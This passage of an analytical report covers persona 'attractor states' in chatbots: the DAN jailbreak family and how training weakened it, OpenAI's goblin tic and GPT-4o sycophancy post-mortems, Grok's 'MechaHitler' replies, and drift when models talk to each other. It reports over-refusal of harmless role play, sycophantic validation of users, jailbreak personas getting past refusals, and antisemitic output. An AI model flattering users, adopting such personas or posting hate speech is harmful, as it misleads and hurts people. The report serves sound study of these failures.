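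The success rate without a jailbreak barely changed over the same period and was 41.6% in November. By then, GPT-3.5 was far less likely to answer a question inside one of these prompts than the same question asked plainly. When given the prompts that had stopped working, the model even refused to add 1 and 1. So OpenAI's change seems to have targeted the prompts rather than the questions that came with them. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard, which could be in the model's weights or in a separate filter. The safeguard was sensitive to wording, and three jailbreaks from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

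### Training on collected jailbreaks

Developers can turn a jailbreak into a training example by pairing it with the reply they wanted. Willison (2023) quotes an account of how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. Researchers had one chatbot try to make another misbehave, then added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

Users also wrote many attacks of their own, in addition to those that came from a chatbot. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a public website that collected jailbreak prompts and ranked them by users' votes from early 2023 to 2024. Such a ranking is as useful to developers as it is to people looking for a working prompt. Sean McGregor, who founded the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that users' queries were helping OpenAI build its guardrails.

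OpenAI has not confirmed that it trained on DAN prompts in particular. If it had, we would expect the results from November 2023, when the best prompt from the large, well-known families had lost more of its effectiveness than the best prompt from the obscure families. But a filter built from the same public prompts could have produced the same pattern.

The persona theory's selection rule suggests that each training example in which the model refuses to play DAN makes the Assistant more probable after similar requests, because the Assistant is the character most likely to refuse. This training would not necessarily make the model less able to write as DAN. By 6 February 2023, Reddit users were already wondering whether the name "DAN" had begun to trigger refusals.

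This kind of training can easily make a model refuse harmless requests. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, many of which also ask the model to play a character. A model that learns to reject all role play would also refuse to help people with their novels.

The name DAN survived after the prompts fell out of use. In March 2024, TikTok users shared videos of people flirting with "Dan" in ChatGPT's voice mode, a persona apparently descended from DAN 5.0. DAN also appeared unprompted in o3-mini's written reasoning during the reward experiment described earlier, so the model had presumably learned the character from text about it.

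### Role-play requests to newer models

The old prompts now seem largely ineffective. Future AGI, a company that sells a filter for such prompts, tried DAN and two other classic jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 in July and August 2026, and the model blocked all three. This was a single vendor's test, run before GPT-6 reached ChatGPT. Similarly, *PrompTrend* (2025) reports that jailbreaks from online communities rarely worked on the models it tested. The success rate was 2.8% for jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub.

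*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that chatbots' replies became less toxic over time while users' jailbreak attempts stayed about as simple. This suggests that the models improved rather than that users gave up. But toxicity is a poor measure of whether a persona like DAN has worked. In tests by Shen and colleagues, only 0.01% of replies to DAN's family of prompts counted as toxic, although many answered forbidden questions.

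Role play can still prevent refusals in some models that people use today. Chowdhury and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their refusal rates fell from between 41% and 99% on plain requests to 10% or less under role play. In three of the four, the role-play condition also lacked a standard system message, which may account for part of the drop. The fourth, Gemma 2, had no system message in either condition. All four models are far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about how those would respond.

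### Persistence and lapses

DAN did not draw conversations in from many starting points. The prompts varied a great deal, but each of them asked for the character.

Reports on whether DAN persisted are mixed. The user who created version 5.0 wrote that it "really does stay in character", but also that ChatGPT sometimes "snaps awake" and refuses to play DAN again. In one early exchange the chatbot ended an answer with "Stay in character!", and users often had to send such reminders themselves. Any persistence is weak evidence of an attractor state, because the request for DAN was normally still in the context window.

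When ChatGPT fell out of the DAN role, it returned to the Assistant persona on its own, but it resumed DAN only if the user pushed for it. The Assistant was therefore the attractor, and the user had to keep the model in the DAN persona.

Self-conditioning explains why a lapse from the DAN persona could be hard to undo. Nardo's argument about rebels applies in reverse to DAN. A character who never refuses can't have written a refusal, so a single refusal in the transcript is strong evidence that the Assistant is speaking. Refusal was also the most persistent of the three behaviours that Simhi and colleagues measured.

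A controlled study of milder characters found the same pull towards the Assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, among them the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans, in others. The researchers inserted test questions at ten points in each conversation and compared the answers with those the same model gave without a persona.

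The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. The models' scores on a personality test moved from the character's towards the plain model's. By the last round, an automated search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the two. The system prompt described the character throughout, and no conversation came close to filling the context window, so the models still had the instruction.

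Refusals followed the same pattern. Models with a persona were at first more willing than plain models to answer harmful questions, but the gap narrowed as the conversation went on. After 102 rounds as Lestat, Gemma 3 27B responded to a question about crack cocaine by describing itself as a "safe and helpful AI assistant".

These results support the view that the Assistant is itself an attractor state, but with some reservations. The Assistant usually receives messages such as requests for recipes, so the user's input also pushed the models back towards that role. Larger models held their characters better. In the interviews, models became more likely to refuse harmless questions, and this change was greater than in plain models. Gemma 3, playing a witch, at first helped to plan a massacre scene for a television show but refused after 102 rounds, which shows a drift towards caution rather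 than a simple return to the default. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also did not test characters that users had designed to break rules, so DAN might have faded faster or slower than the characters they tested.

Sydney differed in both respects, since it appeared without a request and came back after Roose changed the subject. If Bing's model had as little post-training as outsiders suspect, its Assistant persona would have been a weaker attractor than ChatGPT's.

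A request for DAN is visible in the user's message, so developers can collect such requests and train on them. Sydney appeared without such a request, so Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of every conversation.

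## Modes created by rewards and product updates: goblins, flattery and Grok's "MechaHitler"

Unlike jailbreak personas, which users have to ask for, some modes are already present when a user opens a new chat. Developers create them by accident, through a reward in training or a line in the system prompt. OpenAI has published post-mortems of two such cases, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published one of a third. These accounts describe how each mode arose and was fixed in more detail than Microsoft ever gave for Sydney, though outsiders can rarely check them.

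### How goblins got into ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed, because the words appeared in metaphors and a single "little goblin" did no harm.

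GPT-5.4 brought a much larger increase in goblin mentions in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that some users complained the word turned up in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI looked at which conversations contained it. Nerdy, one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as in all other responses.

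The Nerdy system prompt was part of the reason. In it, OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. But the prompt did not mention goblins, and mentions of them had kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

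That percentage measures how often responses with creatures scored higher, not how much higher they scored. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and they may have scored higher for that playfulness rather than for the word itself. Either way, training would have made the word more common. OpenAI does not explain why the model's jokes featured goblins in particular. According to Gizmodo, some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, so the reward may have amplified an existing habit.

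### Why the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In theory the effect could have stayed there. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and its ideal result is:

p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Here p is the probability of response y to prompt x before training, p′ is the probability afterwards, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Where no reward applies, r is zero and the probabilities don't change. A real network cannot follow this formula exactly, because it uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy prompt, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely in one case can also make it more likely in the other.

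As a made-up example, suppose training multiplies the odds that a reply mentions a creature by ten, with or without the Nerdy prompt. With the prompt, the rate rises from 1% to about 9%, which users would easily notice. Without it, the rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, which few would notice. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

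The figures from live use vary more. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 for each personality. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. This comparison reflects every change between the two releases, so it does not contradict the measurements from training. It suggests that the habit spread most to personalities that resembled Nerdy, and that a prompt for brisk, formal answers could limit it.

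In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "goblin", with the same system prompt before every example. They then counted how often the models used the word under that prompt and under others. They did this with each of 15 training prompts, and did the same for three other behaviours, including sycophancy, which made 120 fine-tuned models in all.

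How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. When Qwen3-4B learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. Zhao and colleagues explain this by saying that the model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. In their account, if the training prompt brings out a character close to the default, training changes the default itself and the habit appears under every prompt, while a habit learned by a character unlike the default stays with that character.

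To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default position before any fine-tuning. The farther a prompt moved the activations, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also replaced some of a trained model's activations with those of the original model. In models with a confined goblin habit, replacing activations at the system prompt weakened the habit. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, the habit weakened when they replaced activations at the few tokens that open every reply, whatever the system prompt.

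On this theory, though, goblins learned under Nerdy should mostly have stayed there. One of Zhao and colleagues' 15 prompts, Playful Mentor, sounds much like OpenAI's. A model trained under it mentioned goblins 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. But in a second experiment, the researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained the same habit under a particular character. Averaged over three characters, the gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. If ordinary training data already contains goblins, teaching a character to mention them no longer confines the habit to that character.

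### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI thinks goblins got into ordinary training data through the model's own writing. Its account describes a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the responses that the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those responses as examples for fine-tuning.
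5. The model becomes more likely to produce the word, and the next round begins from a higher rate.

A short formula shows when such a loop runs away. Let g(n) be the share of responses with a goblin in the nth model, h the share in human-written examples, and m the fraction of the fine-tuning data that the previous model wrote. Let k be the factor by which reward and selection enrich that model's writing with goblins. If each model reproduces the rate in its data, and the rates are small, then:

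g(n+1) = (1 − m) × h + m × k × g(n)

If m × k is below 1, the rate settles at (1 − m) × h / (1 − m × k). If half the data is model-written and the enrichment is 1.5, the rate settles at twice the human rate. If the enrichment is 2.5 instead, m × k is 1.25 and the rate does not settle. It eventually grows by about a quarter with each new model, until goblins are too common for the formula to apply. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a modest reward can have a large effect after several generations.

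The evidence for the loop is suggestive. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had first encouraged it. But OpenAI did not report training a model on the same data with the creatures removed. That comparison would show how much the reused responses contributed and how much came directly from the reward.

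### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped sharply. Retiring it removed the prompt under which most of them appeared but did not change the model's weights. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

The formula suggests why it makes sense to both remove the reward and filter the data. Without the reward, k falls to 1, but the old responses are still in the data. If half the data is model-written, the excess over the human rate only halves with each new model. A filter removes the excess at once if it covers the right words, but a model that has learned to mention small creatures in general could start using one that the filter doesn't cover.

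These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Users discovered the line, which appeared twice, when OpenAI published the prompt on GitHub.

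PC Gamer's writer called the instruction a band-aid, which seems right for GPT-5.5. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the creatures back. For later models, OpenAI filtered the training data, but it says only that this makes goblins "less likely to over-appear", and its post-mortem contains no figures for a model trained on the filtered data.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep such a habit from spreading to other prompts while the model learns it. They penalized any change in how the model answers without a system prompt. With the penalty, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under its training prompt and 4.5% under other prompts. Without it, the rate under other prompts was 39%. A company could use such a penalty without knowing in advance which word would spread, although the results come from much smaller models than GPT-5.5.

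OpenAI could find the goblin habit with a simple text search for the word. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that most habits that leak out of their training context will be much harder to spot, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or in how it frames an ambiguous question. It concludes that such leaks are probably far more common than the known cases. No count supports this, but the flattery OpenAI had shipped a year earlier shows how a more diffuse habit can escape the tests.

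### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version praised users extravagantly. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

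Changes that look harmless one at a time can do this when combined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and that each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer 1 point ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 1 point ahead, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

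Good independent evidence shows that users' ratings favour flattery, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. In experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science*, advice that validated people made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they rated the validating chatbots more highly. A thumbs-up therefore shows that an answer pleased someone, but not necessarily that it helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

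The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's longer post-mortem does not list this among the causes.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and the results looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. That test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured whether the model pleased people and the update had made it more pleasing.

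Some expert testers who talked to the model warned that it felt "slightly off". OpenAI trusted the quantitative results over their impressions and later called that the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI was warned. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the version known internally as "HH" won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway. If that is correct, OpenAI staff had identified the mode as sycophancy before launch, and better tests alone would not have prevented its release.

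OpenAI decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then changed its review process so that behaviour or personality problems can block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned a trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch.

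The rollback made GPT-4o less sycophantic, but the model still tended to flatter users. The Decoder notes that the restored version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy. Allan Brooks's month of delusion, described earlier, took place in May, after the rollback. According to The Decoder, OpenAI brought back customisable personalities and a warmer tone that October because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

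Flattery also spreads more easily than many other traits. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers in a single field and measured how often the same trait appeared in other fields. The two rates were related by a straight line after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

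Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α is 0 and β is 1, the trait is exactly as common in the other field as in the one it was trained in. Sycophancy came close to this. A model that learned to flatter people when they asked legal questions did so about as often when they asked about finance or sport.

Unsafe advice, a trait related to emergent misalignment, usually spread less. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced its spread further by training only the last few layers of the network, but this made almost no difference to sycophancy. Their results suggest that a developer who rewards flattery in some conversations should expect it in the rest. They studied fields of knowledge rather than rewards or personalities, so the results do not explain how OpenAI's update went wrong.

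### Grok and "MechaHitler"

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a name that fits a video-game villain. In some cases nobody had prompted it to bring up the Nazis. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

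xAI attributed the replies to instructions rather than a reward. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds Grok unexpectedly brought back old instructions. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which matter. These pointed to three lines, which told Grok that it was not afraid to "offend people who are politically correct", to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

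According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction to match the thread's tone strengthened the effect of any hateful posts, and Grok's reply then became part of the thread it read before replying again. This resembles self-conditioning, except that it happened in a thread on X instead of a private chat.

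The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline. The company removed the old code, reorganised the surrounding system and published the new system prompt. It did not publish the results of its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell whether one line would have been enough to cause the extreme replies or how often Grok gave them.

Musk also blamed the underlying model. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Both explanations can be true. The instructions made a certain kind of speaker more likely, and the model could imitate that speaker because it had learned from text by such people.

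The permission to offend also seems insufficient by itself. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the episode, but the prompt for Grok 4, released days later, still allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. That condition matters, and the absence of the instruction to mirror other people's posts may matter too.

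The MechaHitler name also returned through web search. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that name as its answer. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and the line it added to the prompt, which requires responses to stem from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok. As with Sydney, the chatbot's published outputs had become part of its input. This feedback loop through a search engine took about a week, compared with months for OpenAI's loop through training data.

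### How far each mode spread and how fast developers undid it

| | Goblins | Flattery | "MechaHitler" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A reward for playful style that also raised the scores of creature words | Several changes together, including a reward based on users' ratings | Old instructions that a code update brought back |
| Intended effect | Playful answers under the Nerdy personality | A more intuitive and helpful default personality | Engaging replies on X |
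| Actual reach | Other personalities, and a later model that never had Nerdy | Emotional and risky conversations throughout ChatGPT | Praise of Hitler, then a later model through web search |
| Time to first effective repair | About four months from the first count to the end of Nerdy | About three days to a new system prompt, five to a full rollback | 16 hours to shutdown |

Developers can undo an instruction quickly because it is not in the model's weights. Once xAI deleted the lines, Grok generated new replies without them, although old threads on X still contained what it had written. The flattery was at least partly in the weights, but OpenAI still undid most of it within a week because it had kept an earlier version that users could go back to.

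No such version was available for the goblins. The habit had grown over several releases, and by the time OpenAI understood it, going back to a model without it would have meant giving up months of other improvements. The repair was slow mainly because the problem took so long to notice. Antisemitic posts and absurd praise drew complaints within hours or days, while a slightly overused word spread into the next model's training data between November and March.

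### Whether a verbal habit is an attractor state

Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that is "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Counting mentions of goblins is therefore not enough to identify a tic, because some mentions are relevant, such as those in an answer about folklore. One also has to judge how many were out of place, as OpenAI did when it decided that mentions of frogs were not a tic.

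A tic can meet the first test of an attractor state, since goblins turned up in conversations on many subjects. But an attractor state also has to persist through a conversation, and a reply that follows a goblin metaphor need not continue it. Self-conditioning probably makes a second goblin somewhat more likely, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether it does, because they are broken down by model and personality, not by turn. Until someone tests this, "habit" is the more accurate word. A researcher could insert a goblin into some conversations and not others, then compare how often the word appears in later replies on unrelated subjects.

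Flattery is a better candidate for an attractor state, because an assistant that has endorsed a user's theory may keep endorsing it to stay consistent. The return of flattery in later versions of ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it seems, because users kept rewarding warmth and OpenAI kept responding to them, so that pressure never went away. MechaHitler similarly depended on Grok's instructions, at least until Grok began finding the name on the web.

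The idea of an attractor fits the goblins better if each step is a new model rather than a new turn in a conversation. Each model's responses help to train the next, much as each reply in a chat helps to produce the next, and GPT-5.5 picked up the goblin habit without the personality that had started it. Whether later models would have kept the habit without the reward depends on how much of each model's data came from the one before. OpenAI sensibly removed the reward and filtered the data together, so nobody saw what training on earlier models' responses would have done by itself.

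## What models drift towards when they talk to each other

OpenAI could find mentions of goblins in its models' replies by searching for the word, but most tendencies aren't tied to a single word. Researchers can bring out some of them through self-play, where models talk to each other. No person is there to change the subject or object to it, so a bias too small to notice in one reply can build up over many.

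Let x(n) be how far the nth reply leans towards some theme, k the fraction of that lean that carries over to the next reply, and b the small amount that the model adds each time:

x(n+1) = k × x(n) + b

As long as k is below 1, the lean settles at b / (1 − k). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bias b is 1 on a scale from 0 to 100. If a user keeps asking about train times and spreadsheets, k might stay at 0.5, and the lean would settle at 2. In self-play, k might be 0.98, and with the same bias the lean would settle at 50.

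### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known result of self-play comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model). Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them only open-ended prompts, such as "You have complete freedom", according to Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself*. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, in more than 90% of the conversations the copies began with philosophy, moved on to thanking each other and ended in symbols, with a very small vocabulary. IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* quotes a late exchange in which rows of spiral emoji surround lines such as "All becomes One becomes All".

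Anthropic came across the bliss state while looking for something else. In the interview with Bowman and Fish, one of them describes testing prompts inspired by odd behaviour that people had reported online. That behaviour was very hard to reproduce, but the bliss state turned up everywhere.

How common the state was depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a new round of the test on seven Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns each. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of that round, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Opus 4, but at only about 35%, compared with about 72% for Claude Sonnet 4. The 35% figure need not contradict the higher one reported earlier for Opus 4, since a conversation can include consciousness without having it as its main topic.

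An invitation to do anything might itself encourage mystical conversation, but Anthropic also ran tests in which the models had specific roles, including harmful ones. IFLScience reports that about 13% of these interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one of them, an "auditor" model was supposed to draw out dangerous reward-seeking behaviour, and Opus 4 ended up writing poems and signing them with an old Sanskrit word for Buddha. Models can therefore reach this state from very different openings, though much less often.

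The final phase may also occur only if the model cannot end the conversation. When Anthropic let Claude end its conversations with itself, Claude ended them at turn 7 on average.

Conversations like this were rare with human users. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of an Opus 4 version and found 1,787 in which Claude showed signs of extreme happiness. About 4% of those, or roughly 70 conversations, fell into a group about consciousness and recursive self-reflection. That is about 0.03% of all the conversations screened. The screening would have missed any mystical conversation in which Claude did not sound especially happy.

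### A small bias, repeated

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander explains the bliss state as a slight bias that repetition magnifies. He starts with an example from image generation, in which Gene Kogan asked ChatGPT hundreds of times to redraw a photograph as it would look five seconds later, each time using the latest picture. The scene changed plausibly at first, but in the end everyone in it was a monstrous caricature of a Black person. The same thing happens when the request is simply to copy a picture. Alexander suggests that the model has a slight bias towards adding diversity to an image, and that each round adds a little more.

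He thinks Claude's equivalent is being "kind of a hippie". Anthropic presumably trained it to be compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the model also picked up other traits of people like that, including an interest in consciousness. An answer about flatworm genetics shows no detectable trace of this persona, but when two copies talk with no other subject to discuss, they can strengthen it with every turn.

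Alexander's account explains why a conversation would drift, but not why it drifts towards bliss. He notes that Claude's most consistent trait is its concern for animals, so one might expect two copies to end up discussing animal rights. The equation above suggests a possible answer, because the outcome depends on k as well as b. Thanks tend to prompt more thanks, so gratitude may carry over from one reply to the next better than an opinion about farming does, but nobody has measured this. The account also doesn't explain why the phases come in a regular order, or why the language shrinks to emoji instead of growing into a long sermon.

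It is also unclear why the state became so prominent in Claude 4. Fish said in the interview that other Anthropic models do something similar, to varying degrees, and that Anthropic was very uncertain about what had changed since Claude 3.7. Alexander leaves open whether Claude feels any of the bliss it describes.

### Where other models end up

In the 30-turn LessWrong experiments of February 2026, conversations ended quite differently depending on the model. GPT-5.2 tended towards engineering. Some conversations between copies of Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into explicit sexual content, which was unusual among the models tested. The open models OLMo and Trinity Large often ended by repeating the same text word for word.

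One reader measured the repetition by compressing the transcripts, since repetitive text shrinks the most. Trinity Large's transcripts shrank to about 1/57 of their original size, while those of GPT-5.2 and several Claude models shrank to between 1/12 and 1/10. Another reader ran two copies of GPT-4o in the same set-up. They wrote polite, numbered advice on "stakeholder engagement", and each reply expanded on the one before.

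A conversation can end strangely without having reached an attractor state. In one conversation, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had been a human facilitator all along. The experimenter had seen this only once, and a reader pointed out that the conversation stopped only because it reached the 30-turn limit.

The experimenter's tentative theory was that long self-play produces conversations so unlike those in training that the model gradually loses the Assistant persona and returns to the habits of its base model. Results from OLMo partly support this. Versions from early in its fine-tuning mostly repeated tokens, much as the base model did, and later versions became more coherent. Steering a model's activations away from the Assistant can also produce mystical speech. But the theory does not easily explain GPT-4o's advice on stakeholders, which sounds very typical of the Assistant.

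Each reply can follow naturally from the one before and still lead to a subject that the model would not choose if asked. An end state may therefore not reflect a preference, even though only the model decides where the conversation goes. One reader compared this to finishing a bowl of crisps one at a time and feeling worse for it.

### Measuring the drift in debates

These catalogues depend on someone reading transcripts and naming a theme. Ko and Geiping instead measured where debates between two copies of a model ended. The system prompt placed both copies in an online discussion forum and gave one a viewpoint in favour and the other a viewpoint against. The 20 subjects ranged from school uniforms to the death penalty. Each debate ran for 20 turns after a neutral opening message.

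The paper's abstract mentions seven models, but its main self-play table covers eight and its list of models contains ten. The analysis of mixed pairs includes seven. The eighth model in the self-play table, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in self-play, in conversations of 10 turns.

Ko and Geiping used the 384 topic-adjusted numbers that represent each reply to calculate a "basin separation score" for each model. The score is the average squared distance between the model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's final replies from their own centre. They interpret a score above 1 as a sign that the two sets of replies are separate.

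The score is above 1 for every model, but it could hardly be otherwise. The average squared distance between two sets of points is always the squared distance between their centres plus both spreads:

average of |a − b|² = |μ(A) − μ(B)|² + W(A) + W(B)

Dividing by W(A) gives:

score = 1 + (|μ(A) − μ(B)|² + W(B)) / W(A)

No part of the second term can be negative. Even two models whose final replies had the same centre and spread would score 2. The ratios of 1.5 to 4.1 quoted earlier are values of this score, so they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

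Ko and Geiping's appendix has more useful figures. The centroid score is the average squared distance from the nearest rival's final replies to A's centre, divided by W(A). The F-ratio compares how far apart all the models' centres are with A's own spread. The last column of the table shows the spread of a model's replies across different topics at the final turn, relative to the first.

| Model | Basin score | Centroid score | F-ratio | Change in topic spread |
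|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 4.10 | × 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 2.14 | × 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.06 | × 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 0.98 | × 1.49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | × 1.48 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | × 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | × 1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.51 | × 2.59 |

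In every row the basin score is 1 more than the centroid score, which follows from the algebra. Four models have a centroid score below 1, which means that the final replies of Gemini Flash, the nearest other model, are closer to each one's centre than its own replies are on average. So not every model's final replies are closer to one another than to any other model's.

Even the centroid score overstates how distinct the models are, because it still includes the rival's spread. After subtracting that spread, the squared distance to the rival's centre exceeds the model's own spread only for Gemini Flash (by 9%) and Claude Haiku (by 7%). By the F-ratio, three of the eight models stand out clearly.

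The models may still be distinguishable despite these low figures, because the spread adds up variation in hundreds of directions. Two groups can be easy to tell apart along one direction even if they vary widely in all the others. Ko and Geiping also tested whether the final replies cluster by model, using a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. The score was only 0.07, but randomly reshuffling the model labels would rarely produce a score that high (p < 0.001).

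The two controls mentioned earlier provide better evidence. With new random draws, each model's conversations ended in similar regions, and with neutral roles, the models still moved apart from a shared starting region. Ko and Geiping judged both results from plots rather than with a separate test. These results and the other figures support the view that each model has a characteristic way of ending a debate, but the regions are broad and several overlap.

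The last column is evidence against calling all of these regions attractors. Conversations that enter an attractor should become more alike, but this happened for only three of the eight models. For the other five, debates on different topics ended further apart than they started.

Across the debates, the models disagreed less as they went on. A language model scored every turn for traits such as agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. This resembles the shift in Claude's conversations from philosophy to mutual gratitude, but the debating models had instructions to take opposite sides.

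### When two different models talk

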